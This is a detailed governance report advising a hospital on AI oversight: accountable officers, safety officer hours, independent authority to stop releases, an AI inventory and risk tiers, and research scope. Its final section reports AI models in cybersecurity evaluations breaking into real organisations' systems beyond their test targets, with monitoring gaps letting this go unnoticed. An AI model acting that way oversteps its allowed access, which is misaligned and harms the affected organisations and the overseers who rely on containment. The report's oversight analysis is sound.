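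The auditors also asked ten components about one AI use each. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Findings from ten selected cases can't be generalised to the 378 that the department has reported, but they suggest that a department can have responsible AI leads and still leave people unsure about something as basic as monitoring.

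The third arrangement still suits the hospital best. Three or four officers could cover the ten departments, each taking a group that uses similar systems. The centre should be responsible for the rulebook, approve the riskiest systems and have the power to stop any of them. It should also meet the officers on fixed dates, because meetings held only when people have time will be the first thing dropped in a busy year.

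### The Ministry of Defence's named officers

The UK Ministry of Defence already has officers of this kind and describes their work in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which lists 17 component organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Each has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), a senior leader who answers for its responsible use of AI. The RAISO makes sure that the organisation has suitable processes, policies and ways to escalate a concern. They also oversee training and delegate particular issues to specialists.

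The Ministry of Defence also requires each organisation to send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. The executive board is responsible for the statement and must support it with auditable evidence. Under a similar rule, a hospital board that said every system had an owner would need a list of owners that an auditor could check against the staff directory.

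The Ministry of Defence calls the RAISO's role "strategic and facilitative". RAISOs do not build, test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for technical delivery, assuring individual systems or putting them into operation. In the hospital, a RAISO would make sure there was a working safety process, while a clinical safety officer would assess the X-ray tool. If the hospital copied only the RAISO role, it would have a senior person to oversee assessments but nobody to carry them out.

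Practice varies with an organisation's size. The SSRO, a small regulator of defence contracts, has a working group to monitor implementation and review risks, and its RAISO gives expert guidance on ethics and good practice. The RAISO's role there is more hands-on than in the ministry's general description, which seems sensible because the SSRO is too small to have a separate specialist for everything.

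The ministry keeps each risk at the lowest suitable level and sends the more serious ones upwards. The hospital could adapt its levels as follows:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves in the ministry | Possible hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception | Chief executive, or the board by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment committee | Medical director |
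| Moderate or minor | The component organisation, which may delegate | Clinical safety officer, who may delegate minor risks |

This keeps a minister from having to approve a tool that sorts invoices. It also means the rating determines who sees the project. The Ministry of Defence bases that rating on *residual* risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the X-ray team assumes that radiologists will catch whatever the tool misses. The team could then rate the risk as moderate, and the medical director would never hear about it. If radiologists have started to skim the unflagged images, the rating is too low, and so is the level of approval. Someone outside the project should therefore check the rating, particularly any safeguard that lowers it.

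Risks can go unreported for a similar reason. In the ministry, a project's senior responsible owner has to tell the RAISO about a medium-risk or high-risk system and escalate significant risks, but also has to deliver the project. The hospital should let anyone who works with a system, including a radiographer or a junior data scientist, report a concern directly to the clinical safety officer.

### What the officers reported in 2025

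The RAISOs' statements for 2025 describe an arrangement in its early stages. All the RAISOs said a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people was the biggest challenge. In some organisations, technical experts were helping the RAISO on top of their main jobs. The Ministry of Defence thinks this worked well for some projects but sees a need for more structured support as AI use grows, especially in the larger organisations. It also reports good early results from appointing responsible AI officers at working level, with a clear route to the RAISO.

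Progress was uneven. Some organisations combined strong leadership with technical skill, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Several organisations reported inconsistent contract terms, and those with little experience of AI had trouble judging what suppliers offered.

The ministry also expects more AI systems to pass from research and acquisition teams to the organisations that will operate them, and responsibility will pass with them. Under JSP 936, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) sets a similar rule for the "Accountable Officer", the person who answers for a system at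 its current stage. Before handing over, that officer must document and communicate the system's risks, limitations and controls, and both sides need a record of the transfer. People who worked on earlier stages remain accountable for their own decisions.

The hospital could do this with a one-page document signed by two people. When the research team hands over the X-ray tool, the document would list the tool's known limits, such as the missing images from portable machines and the dependence on one threshold. Until the lead radiographer signs, the research lead remains responsible and the tool stays off the wards.

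The ministry's account summarises organisations' descriptions of their own performance, which limits what we can conclude from it. The ministry concluded that governance matches the level of AI activity, but it did not count the risks that officers had escalated or the projects they had stopped. The reported shortage of expertise is easier to believe because it is unflattering, although people who run a function often report that it needs more staff.

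No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, even though each organisation must produce a statement every year. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 officials told the panel, which includes outside experts, that a refreshed policy might address "governance clarity". Panel members suggested case studies showing who takes decisions besides the RAISOs. They also asked to meet more often, having last met in February.

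Meanwhile, the pressure to move quickly has increased. In a letter to staff published in June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), the Defence Secretary and senior leaders stressed the importance of adopting AI faster than the country's adversaries. In November, Thomas reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026) that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Drafting a document is low-risk compared with selecting a target, so local responsibility may be reasonable here. But if nobody tracks AI use centrally, the ministry will have trouble noticing when many small mistakes have the same cause.

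Outside commentators want more than internal statements. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces use AI. Publishing figures on escalations and stoppages, with sensitive details removed, would be a useful start.

### How much time clinical safety officers have

The health service has better figures on staffing. Roy-Highley and colleagues published *Unfit for the future?* in *BMJ Innovations* in August 2026, and BMJ Group summarised the main results in a press release. The researchers had earlier used freedom of information requests to survey 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards about their digital systems. (An integrated care board plans and pays for health services in one area.) For the new paper, they analysed the written comments in the replies and unpublished data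 on clinical safety officers' hours.

Of the 211 organisations that replied, 163 gave figures for hours. Trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time posts and integrated care boards had 0.4. The comments suggested that the true capacity was lower, because officers typically did the work alongside another job. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time they spent on the safety standards. Eleven had made the role part of a senior leader's job, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. This means safety is represented among senior leaders, but the researchers point out that these leaders have the least time for the work.

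The researchers identified four causes of poor compliance with the standards:

- Staff did not understand the standards well.
- Governance and oversight were immature.
- The processes for assessing systems did not work well.
- Organisations treated the clinical safety officer's role as an extra duty instead of a profession.

They argue that each problem makes the others worse. A trust that does not understand the standards may see no reason to keep a register of its systems. Without a register it cannot count the systems it has not assessed, and without that count an officer will find it hard to make the case for another post. Some replies fit this pattern. Thirty-seven organisations claimed a legal exemption from answering, most often because of the cost and time involved, and commonly explained that the data were inaccessible or that they had no central register.

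Written comments in reply to an information request are weak evidence about causes because nobody could ask follow-up questions. The study also left out general practice and adult social care, and it cannot show that a trust would comply better if it hired more officers. Grimes and Oskrochi, who both co-authored the original survey, argue in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that safety officers need dedicated time. They declare a commercial interest, as both sell digital compliance services through a consultancy.

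However, HSSIB, which has no commercial interest, also found that trusts may not give clinical safety officers adequate resources, according to Patient Safety Learning. *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, a sponsored article in Digital Health, reports a 2024 survey in which the officers complained of too little capacity and weak support from senior leaders.

### Working out the hours

The hospital can check its own position with a short calculation. Suppose 80 of its 120 systems have no adequate safety assessment. This is realistic, since Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, found an average of 107 digital systems per trust, and a typical trust lacked full safety documents for about three-quarters of them. Suppose also that an assessment takes 60 hours, and that a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year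 after holidays, sickness and training. The 60 and 1,600 hours are assumptions, which the hospital should replace with its own figures.

- Work to do: 80 systems × 60 hours = 4,800 hours
- Time available: 1.3 posts × 1,600 hours = 2,080 hours a year
- Time to clear the backlog: 4,800 ÷ 2,080 = 2.3 years

That holds only if the officers do nothing else. If they spend half their time on other work, they have 1,040 hours a year left and need 4.6 years.

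Even this is optimistic, because the other 40 systems also need reviewing. If each takes ten hours a year, only 640 hours remain for the backlog, and the officers will need seven and a half years to clear it. If the hospital also introduces 11 new systems a year, assessing those will take 660 hours, so the backlog will grow.

The first estimate depends on how long an assessment takes. It falls from 2.3 years to 1.2 if each assessment takes 30 hours, and rises to 4.6 if each takes 120. A few very large trusts also raise the average number of systems. The median trust had 49, of which about 37 would lack full assurance. Staff filling 1.3 posts could assess those 37 in 13 months if they had no other work. Large trusts may well employ more officers than small ones, so 2.3 years is not a forecast for the whole country.

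The same calculation gives integrated care boards a more manageable workload. The average board had eight systems, and even if it had assessed none of them, someone working 0.4 of a post could assess them all in nine months. However, someone who does only eight assessments will not get much practice.

Three full-time officers with no other duties could clear the hospital's backlog in a year, since 3 × 1,600 hours is 4,800 hours. If the hospital cannot afford them, it can begin with the ten systems that could do the most harm. At 60 hours each, those would take the existing officers about seven months, even with half their time spent on other work. The hospital should also slow the arrival of new systems until it has the staff to assess them. Managers will dislike this, but otherwise the list of unassessed systems will grow without the hospital acknowledging it.

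Sharing work would also help. The *BMJ Innovations* paper favours combining centralised assessment with local risk management, so that 100 trusts do not each assess the same product from scratch. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes, however, that some risks depend on how each organisation uses a system. Another hospital's assessment of the X-ray tool could cover its software faults, but this hospital would still need to check whether its own radiologists had time to look at 9,900 false alarms.

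The hospital should write the agreed hours into job descriptions and pay for cover. A consultant with two days a week for safety work will spend both in the clinic if nobody else can see the patients. Each officer also needs a trained deputy, or the hospital will have to stop releases or approve them unchecked the first time the officer takes a fortnight's holiday.

### Who can stop a release

Suppose the project lead for the X-ray tool has promised to have it running by April, and also writes the clinical safety officer's annual appraisal. In March, the officer finds that nobody has tested the tool on images from portable machines. If the officer withholds approval, the delay will be certain, immediate and easy to blame on them. Going ahead might cause no harm, and if it did, a missed tumour might come to light two years later, when nobody would connect it with the release. If one release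 in twenty has a serious fault, an officer who approves everything will be right 19 times out of 20.

Even without a threat from the project lead, the officer knows what a helpful colleague would do and may list the portable machines as something to fix in the next version. The person who can stop a release should therefore not report to the person whom the hospital rewards for releasing it.

This argument rests on incentives, and neither the defence reports nor the NHS study tested whether officers with separate managers stop more unsafe systems. Still, the Ministry of Defence accepts the principle for large projects and those with significant ethical risks, and recommends that they have an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism. A safety or quality manager may serve as the ethics manager only if the organisation can demonstrate that person's competence and independence.

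The Pentagon has moved in the other direction. Its chief AI office both promotes AI and oversees its responsible use, and it used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In an August 2025 memo, the Deputy Secretary placed it under the head of research and engineering. The stated purpose was to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). This does not prove that oversight has suffered, but an official in the office who wants to slow a project now has one more layer of management to get through.

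A similar problem appears among the 11 NHS organisations that gave the safety role to a senior leader. At least one chose its chief clinical information officer, the clinician who usually leads the adoption of digital tools. Such a person understands the technology very well but would also be checking their own programme.

Separating safety assessment from the project team has drawbacks that the hospital should weigh. An outsider has to learn what the team already knows. If that adds five hours to each assessment, the 80 in the backlog will take another 400 hours. The project team may also come to treat safety as somebody else's job and stop looking for hazards. And an officer whose only incentive is to avoid blame has no reason to hurry. If the hospital would find 60 more cancers a year with the X-ray tool, a two-month wait for approval would mean that it finds ten cancers later or not at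 all, and those patients would never know about the delay.

The organisation can manage most of this without hiring a second team. The officer can work alongside radiology, attend its meetings and see the tool in use, while the medical director decides the officer's appraisal, pay and removal. The medical director also wants shorter waiting lists, so some pressure remains, but it no longer comes from someone with a launch date to meet. The project team should still write the first draft of the hazard log. The officer should have a deadline, perhaps ten working days from receiving complete evidence, and should record the harm a delay would do to patients as well as the harm it might prevent.

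The hospital needs to decide beforehand what happens when the project lead and the officer disagree. The project lead can appeal to the medical director and then to the chief executive, but the tool stays off in the meantime. Anyone who overrules the officer must sign the decision and record the reasons in the hazard log. If the officer thinks the executives are ignoring a serious danger, the officer should be able to go directly to the board.

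Stopping a system should require less authority than starting it, so the monitoring rule lets the radiologist on duty switch the tool off. Only the clinical safety officer should be able to authorise turning it back on. The hospital must also make sure the department can manage without the tool, because the radiologist will hesitate to switch it off if that means leaving 300 images unread overnight.

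After a year, the chief executive should compare the date of each assessment with the date the system launched. If most of them match, the officer is probably approving systems that have already launched. An officer who has never delayed a launch may be working with excellent teams, or may have learned not to ask for delays. To find out which, the chief executive can pick three approved systems and have an officer from another hospital assess them again.

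## Listing every AI system and grading its risk

The calculation of safety officers' hours assumed that the hospital has 120 AI systems and knows which ten could do the most harm. To find this out, the hospital needs a register that lists every use of AI and gives each one a *risk tier*, a grade for the harm it could do. The tier determines how many controls apply.

US federal agencies have kept registers like this, called inventories, for several years. They publish most of the entries, so outsiders can see their mistakes. In 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The inventories have since grown to about 3,600 reported uses in 2025, 70% more than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

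### What belongs on the register

The hospital has already adopted a wide definition of AI, which covers the sepsis alarm as well as the X-ray tool. It should also follow OMB in not excluding any system for being too simple, because even a formula with five inputs can put a patient at the bottom of a surgical waiting list.

Deciding what counts as one system is harder. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list "use cases", meaning the specific scenarios in which they develop, buy or use AI. The hospital could make an entry for each purpose a product is used for, and split that entry wherever the owner, the kind of patient or the consequences of a mistake differ. Six wards that dictate clinic letters with the same tool would share an entry. If the cancer unit began drafting chemotherapy plans with it, that use would need a separate entry.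 Without such a rule the total means little, and different ways of counting may partly explain why the number of systems NHS trusts report varies so widely.

Agencies must also list AI built into other software, whoever made it. These features are easy to miss because they can arrive in a routine update, without a new purchase. The hospital's contracts should require suppliers to give notice before adding one, and the IT team should keep it switched off until someone has graded its risk.

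OMB lets an agency use a single entry for the whole organisation to report each of 20 common uses, such as summarising meetings, sorting email and generating code. A high-impact use still needs its own entry. The hospital could do the same, but one of the listed uses, writing first drafts of documents, needs care because it covers discharge letters as well as staff newsletters. A shared entry should cover only uses where no decision about a patient or an employee depends on the output.

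M-25-21 covers research only if its purpose is to build a tool for the agency. The inventory guidance also requires agencies to list a research project if the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operation. Researchers are most likely to overlook the influence on decisions. A doctor who glances at a prototype's output before choosing whom to scan has put the prototype into use, regardless of the study protocol. The hospital should open a short entry when a project starts and require a full one as soon as any of the three conditions applies.

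Asking departments what they use will not find every AI system. GAO reported in 2026 that the US tax agency's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said they had contracts for, to help build criminal cases. Comparing the inventory with the list of contracts could have revealed the omissions. The hospital should compare its own inventory with its contracts, medical device list and research approvals every quarter.

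None of those lists will show a tool that staff adopted without permission. If a junior doctor pastes notes into a free chatbot, for example, there is no invoice to record it. Web traffic to known AI services will reveal some of this use, and an anonymous survey may reveal more, especially if the questions are about which tools save people time instead of who has broken the rules. The hospital should stop any use that sends patient data to a company with which it has no agreement. For other uses, it could give staff 30 days to register a tool without penalty, and offer an approved alternative where one exists. If it blocks everything, some staff will keep using these tools on their own phones, which the IT team can't monitor.

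### Assistants and agents with many uses

A general-purpose assistant is hard to register because the same product can tidy up an email or summarise a patient's history. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, has had this problem with two chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), examined how staff used them in clinical care and documentation. VA had not identified either tool as high-impact, but it had given that grade to a pilot of an ambient scribe, which does a similar job to the one staff asked of the chat tools in some prompts. TechTarget reports that the grade brought the scribe extra safeguards, including ways to detect patterns and errors.

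Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports a VA official's defence that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. The same defence could equally apply to the scribe. An invented allergy in either product's notes puts the patient in much the same danger, so the hospital should grade each use rather than the product.

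The list still needs to record the product and model, because a supplier's update can change every use at once. One main entry can hold the supplier, the model version and the data agreement, with a separate entry beneath it for each use that could affect a patient or an employee. The main entry should also list the uses the hospital permits. The inspector general similarly recommended that VA's health service define the permissible clinical uses of general-purpose chat tools.

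An agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, needs a list of what it can read, change and send. An agent that reads referrals and suggests appointment times can do little damage. If it is also given permission to cancel appointments, it can do far more, even though the model is the same. Any new permission should therefore trigger a new risk grade.

Staff should mark the records that AI helped to write. VA has no way to identify these records afterwards, according to U.S. Medicine, and a search of its patient safety reports found no mention of AI. That might mean that AI had caused no problems, or that nobody had recorded its role in them.

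### What each entry should record

Most of the fields below are adapted from OMB's list. The risk tier history is an addition, and it is important when somebody later disputes a grade.

| Field | What the X-ray tool's entry would hold |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that the hospital never reuses |
| Purpose | Flags chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer |
| Owner | Lead radiographer |
| Maker and version | The in-house team, the model version and the current threshold |
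| Stage | Research, development, pilot, in use or retired, with the date of every change |
| Output and who acts on it | A flag on the image, for a radiologist |
| Data | Where the training and test images came from, any patient data, and known gaps such as portable machines |
| Expected benefit | Extra cancers found, compared with radiologists working alone |
| Risk tier | The tier, who set it, when and why, and every earlier tier |
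| Safety records | Links to the hazard log, test results and training records, and any exceptions with the name of whoever approved them |
| Next review | A date, or sooner if the tool, its threshold or its use changes |

People skip the fields that take thought. GAO found that over a quarter of the tax agency's entries left out how the use would benefit the agency. The hospital's software could block staff from saving an entry with a blank field, but they would then type "improves efficiency", so somebody also has to read the answers. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) add steps to verify the accuracy of its entries.

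An inventory can also be out of date. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a translation tool for immigration interviews that one inventory listed as not yet deployed. The next version, in July 2026, gave a start date of June 2025. Annual updates allow gaps like this, but the hospital can prevent them by having its IT team refuse to connect any system without an entry.

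OMB lets agencies remove a retired use from the inventory after listing it as retired for one year. The hospital should keep its entries much longer, because a tumour the tool missed may be found years after the tool is retired.

### Grading the harm

M-25-21 has only two grades, high-impact and everything else. Three would suit the hospital better, so that it can ask for a moderate amount of work on systems in the middle. Four questions are enough to set the tier:

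- How badly could a mistake hurt someone?
- How many people does the system reach?
- Can anyone undo the mistake in time?
- How much happens without a person checking?

Scoring each answer from one to four and adding up the results can give systems with very different risks the same total. A calculator that suggests doses of a dangerous drug for 40 children a year might total 10, with 4 for severity, 1 for reach, 4 for irreversibility and, because a pharmacist checks every dose, 1 for automation. An unsupervised agent that books meeting rooms for the whole hospital might also total 10, with 1 for severity, 4 for reach, 1 for irreversibility and 4 for automation.

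Severity alone should therefore decide the tier for the most and least harmful uses. A use that could kill or seriously injure someone goes in the high tier, and one that could cause only inconvenience or minor waste goes in the low tier. Everything else starts in the middle tier and moves up if at least two of the other three answers are bad.

| Use | Worst plausible harm | Reach | Can anyone undo it? | Who checks? | Tier |
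|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tool | A missed cancer | 100,000 images a year | Often not | A radiologist | High |
| Assistant that drafts discharge letters | A wrong dose | Thousands of patients | Only if someone notices in time | The doctor who signs | High |
| Ranking job applicants | Someone unfairly loses a job | Hundreds of people | Rarely | A recruiter, who may read only the top of the list | High, raised from medium |
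| Predicting missed appointments | A delayed appointment | Tens of thousands of patients | Yes, by rebooking | A booking clerk | Medium |
| Reordering stationery | A late delivery | The whole hospital | Yes | Nobody | Low |

The hospital should set the system's risk tier before taking any safeguards into account, because the tier determines which safeguards the system needs. The Ministry of Defence's rating of residual risk applies later, once those safeguards are in place, and determines who may approve the system.

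People argue most about how much a person must check the AI's output. In its August 2026 memo on hiring, the US Office of Personnel Management said that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data", evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, quoted in FedScoop, objects that a tool that summarises candidates and makes recommendations will probably have a strong influence on the choice, even if a person makes it.

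The office's test is reasonable as long as someone checks whether the independent review takes place. The X-ray tool might pass the test for images it flags, because radiologists open those expecting to find something, but fail it for unflagged images if radiologists skim them.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or safely stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the deadline passed. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their published inventories.

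VA had the largest task of the agencies that gave figures. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. Another four went back to pre-deployment or were retired, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the requirements. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot, and its inventory had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA told FedScoop its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed an independent review.

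Two agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system, and its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements.

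Hardly anyone used a waiver. The one FedScoop describes exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but the Department of Energy listed that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop. They may still have had the safeguards in place, and a partial government shutdown had restricted Homeland Security for more than 50 days. However, agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration, so the deadline is very unlikely to have surprised them.

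DHS published its update in July, with most of the safeguard fields filled in for its more than 50 high-impact uses. It had also retired "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond, after seven years of use. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" and also deleted its safeguard fields. Because of the exemption for pilots, moving a tool back to that stage can remove its safeguards, as lowering its risk grade can.

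### Correction or avoidance

A reclassification can be an honest correction. Cautious officials had good reason to grade too high when OMB first defined high-impact AI, and the Office of Personnel Management's chief information officer has complained that agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Energy's change looks like an honest correction, because Copilot for Microsoft 365 is office software and much of what people do with it appears on OMB's list of common uses. Leaving it classified as high-impact would have taken reviewers' time away from riskier systems.

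The argument that agencies downgraded uses to avoid work rests on the timing and on how little they explained. The downgrades appeared around a deadline and removed the work that was due. HHS had made similar changes before the deadline. Only two of its nearly 450 uses were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, compared with 59% at VA, 36% at Justice and 23% at DHS. Some difference is natural, because VA runs hospitals while much of HHS's work is research, funding and regulation. But HHS had also downgraded a tool that extracts information about the parents of separated children, reasoning that it only extracts data and is not a principal basis for decisions. If the tool misses a parent's details, staff may not know to look for them.

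The published record cannot settle most of these cases. OMB's list of inventory fields has no place for an earlier grade, so readers have to compare old and new files to discover a change. For the hospital, a downgrade should leave behind the following:

- the old entry, complete with its safeguard fields
- a dated explanation of what had changed, whether the use itself, the facts known about it or only the reading of the rule
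- the names of whoever asked for the change and whoever approved it, from different departments
- evidence of how people work with the output, such as how often they reject it and whether they notice errors that a tester has planted
- for a system moved back to "pilot" or "pre-deployment", a log showing that use fell or stopped

A genuine correction should pass this check easily. If the system's use is the same, it has as many logged users as before, and the project's own manager approved the downgrade a week before the deadline, avoidance is the more likely explanation. The hospital should also count its upgrades, because an organisation that was only correcting errors would usually expect to find some in both directions. DHS's July inventory had only one upgrade, for a passenger screening tool.

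Official reviews since the deadline support the suspicion that agencies under-grade risk, though none of them examined the Energy or EPA changes. The VA inspector general's June report shows that the department's 90 completed entries omitted two chat tools in clinical use. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found in September that it had no process for identifying them. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pandemic-loan fraud detection pilot that was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

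A complete inventory can still be uninformative. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, but the entries give little detail on how immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, go further, arguing that the department has not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

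### Testing whether departments grade alike

Graders can also disagree without anyone trying to avoid work. To find out how often, the hospital can ask two departments to grade the same 50 systems separately. Suppose the results look like this, with the medium and low tiers combined as "not high":

| | Medicine: high | Medicine: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgery: high** | 8 | 9 | 17 |
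| **Surgery: not high** | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| **Total** | 11 | 39 | 50 |

The departments agree on 38 of the 50 systems, or 76%, which sounds respectable. But most systems are not high-risk, so two people who graded at random in these proportions would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa is a measure that discounts this chance agreement:

- Actual agreement: (8 + 30) ÷ 50 = 0.76
- Chance that both say high: 17/50 × 11/50 = 0.075
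- Chance that both say not high: 33/50 × 39/50 = 0.515
- Total chance agreement: 0.075 + 0.515 = 0.59
- Kappa: (0.76 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59) = about 0.42

A kappa of 0 means that the graders agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. These two departments achieved about 42% of the agreement possible beyond chance. In the table, 20 systems have a high grade from at least one department, but only eight have a high grade from both. For the other 12, how much protection a patient gets depends on which department filled in the form.

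With only fifty systems graded, the true kappa could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.7. Surgery looks stricter than medicine, because it graded nine systems as high risk that medicine did not, while medicine graded only three as high risk that surgery did not. But if the departments were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the hospital should not yet accuse medicine of being lax.

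It should start with the 12 disputed systems. Each department explains its grade, then the central team decides and writes half a page on why. Some disputes will be about facts. The surgery department may know that nobody has time to do the check that the medical department's grade relied on. Other disputes will be about the rule, and those decisions will become precedents. Later graders will find a worked example of a familiar system easier to apply than a definition.

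Someone from another department should also grade each new entry, without seeing the first grade. At half an hour each, second grades for all 120 systems would take 60 hours, as long as a single full safety assessment. If the two grades differ, the higher tier should apply until the central team decides.

The central team should approve any downgrade, and any change of stage that would remove controls, before it takes effect, but an upgrade can take effect at once. Some US agencies have set up central checks. FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy has a High-Impact AI Working Group and that the Department of Labor continually reviews its impact assessment forms. The hospital's central team should work to the same deadline as the clinical safety officer.

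The hospital can then repeat the test on 50 of the 70 systems it left out the first time, because graders may remember the answers for the others. If both departments graded 14 systems as high and 32 as not high, and each graded two more as high that the other did not, agreement would be 92% and kappa about 0.82. Both departments could still agree on the wrong grade, so whenever a system in the medium or low tier contributes to serious harm, the central team should reopen its grade and those of any similar systems.

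## Applying safety standards to research

Each research project gets a short entry in the register from the day it starts. The hospital still has to decide which safety rules apply to a data scientist who is trying out an idea on old X-rays, and many published standards don't cover research.

### Why many standards leave research out

A product standard can only be applied to a defined product. To judge whether the X-ray tool finds enough cancers, an assessor has to know which patients it is for, who will read its output and which version to test. A research team may change all three in a week, because the purpose of the project is to find out what the tool is good for. Lawmakers can also point to ethics committees, funders and data protection law, which already govern much research.

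The European Union's AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Exempt work must still comply with other EU law. A French hospital could train an X-ray tool on stored images without coming under the Act, but it could not rely on the second exemption once it tried the tool on patients in a working clinic. The first exemption would not cover a prototype that doctors had begun to consult about their patients, because the prototype would no longer be used solely for research.

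The UK Ministry of Defence takes the opposite approach in JSP 936, which covers research from the start. A team must assess the ethical risks at the outset and again whenever a material change alters them. Experiments with human participants must also follow the ministry's separate rules. Researchers who use AI as a tool, for instance to analyse results, should say so and explain the risk to scientific rigour. However, the directive's cover note warns against handicapping essential research.

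The hospital should copy the ministry's scope. An exemption only removes a legal duty, and the experiment is as risky as it was before.

### What early freedom is worth, and what it can cost

Most research ideas fail, so any safety work on them has a good chance of being wasted. Suppose the hospital starts 40 AI research projects a year and takes four of them into development. Full 60-hour safety assessments of all 40 would take 2,400 hours, more than the 2,080 hours its safety officers have. The hospital would spend 2,160 of those 2,400 hours on projects it later drops. A three-hour check of every project at the start, with full assessments for only the four that go into development, would take 360 hours.

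Research also often exposes people to little risk. If a model running on stored images on a closed server misses a cancer, the error does not affect the patient's care, because nobody is using the model's output to treat them. And researchers who have to justify every change will try fewer changes, including fewer that might reveal a fault.

One argument against lighter rules for research is that defects can persist into later stages of a project. Developers can rewrite the X-ray tool's software in a few months, but they cannot easily recover images that the researchers threw away, or find out why someone labelled a shadow as harmless three years ago. Another argument is that an experiment can itself do harm, as happened at two AI developers in 2026.

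Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computer systems, so that it knows what safeguards they need. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, models that were supposed to attack fictional targets entered the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The earliest incident happened in April, but nobody noticed until July, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact.

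In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges its organisational failures. The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. Its monitoring had concentrated on other work, and for most evaluations it checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The largest gap was in tests run by third parties. In its training programme, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use too long. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first review missed a fourth incident, and that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. Most of this is the company's own account, although in September Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its staff and records.

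OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a research model was mainly responsible. The company had no plans to release that model, so a safety standard that applies only from release would not have covered it.

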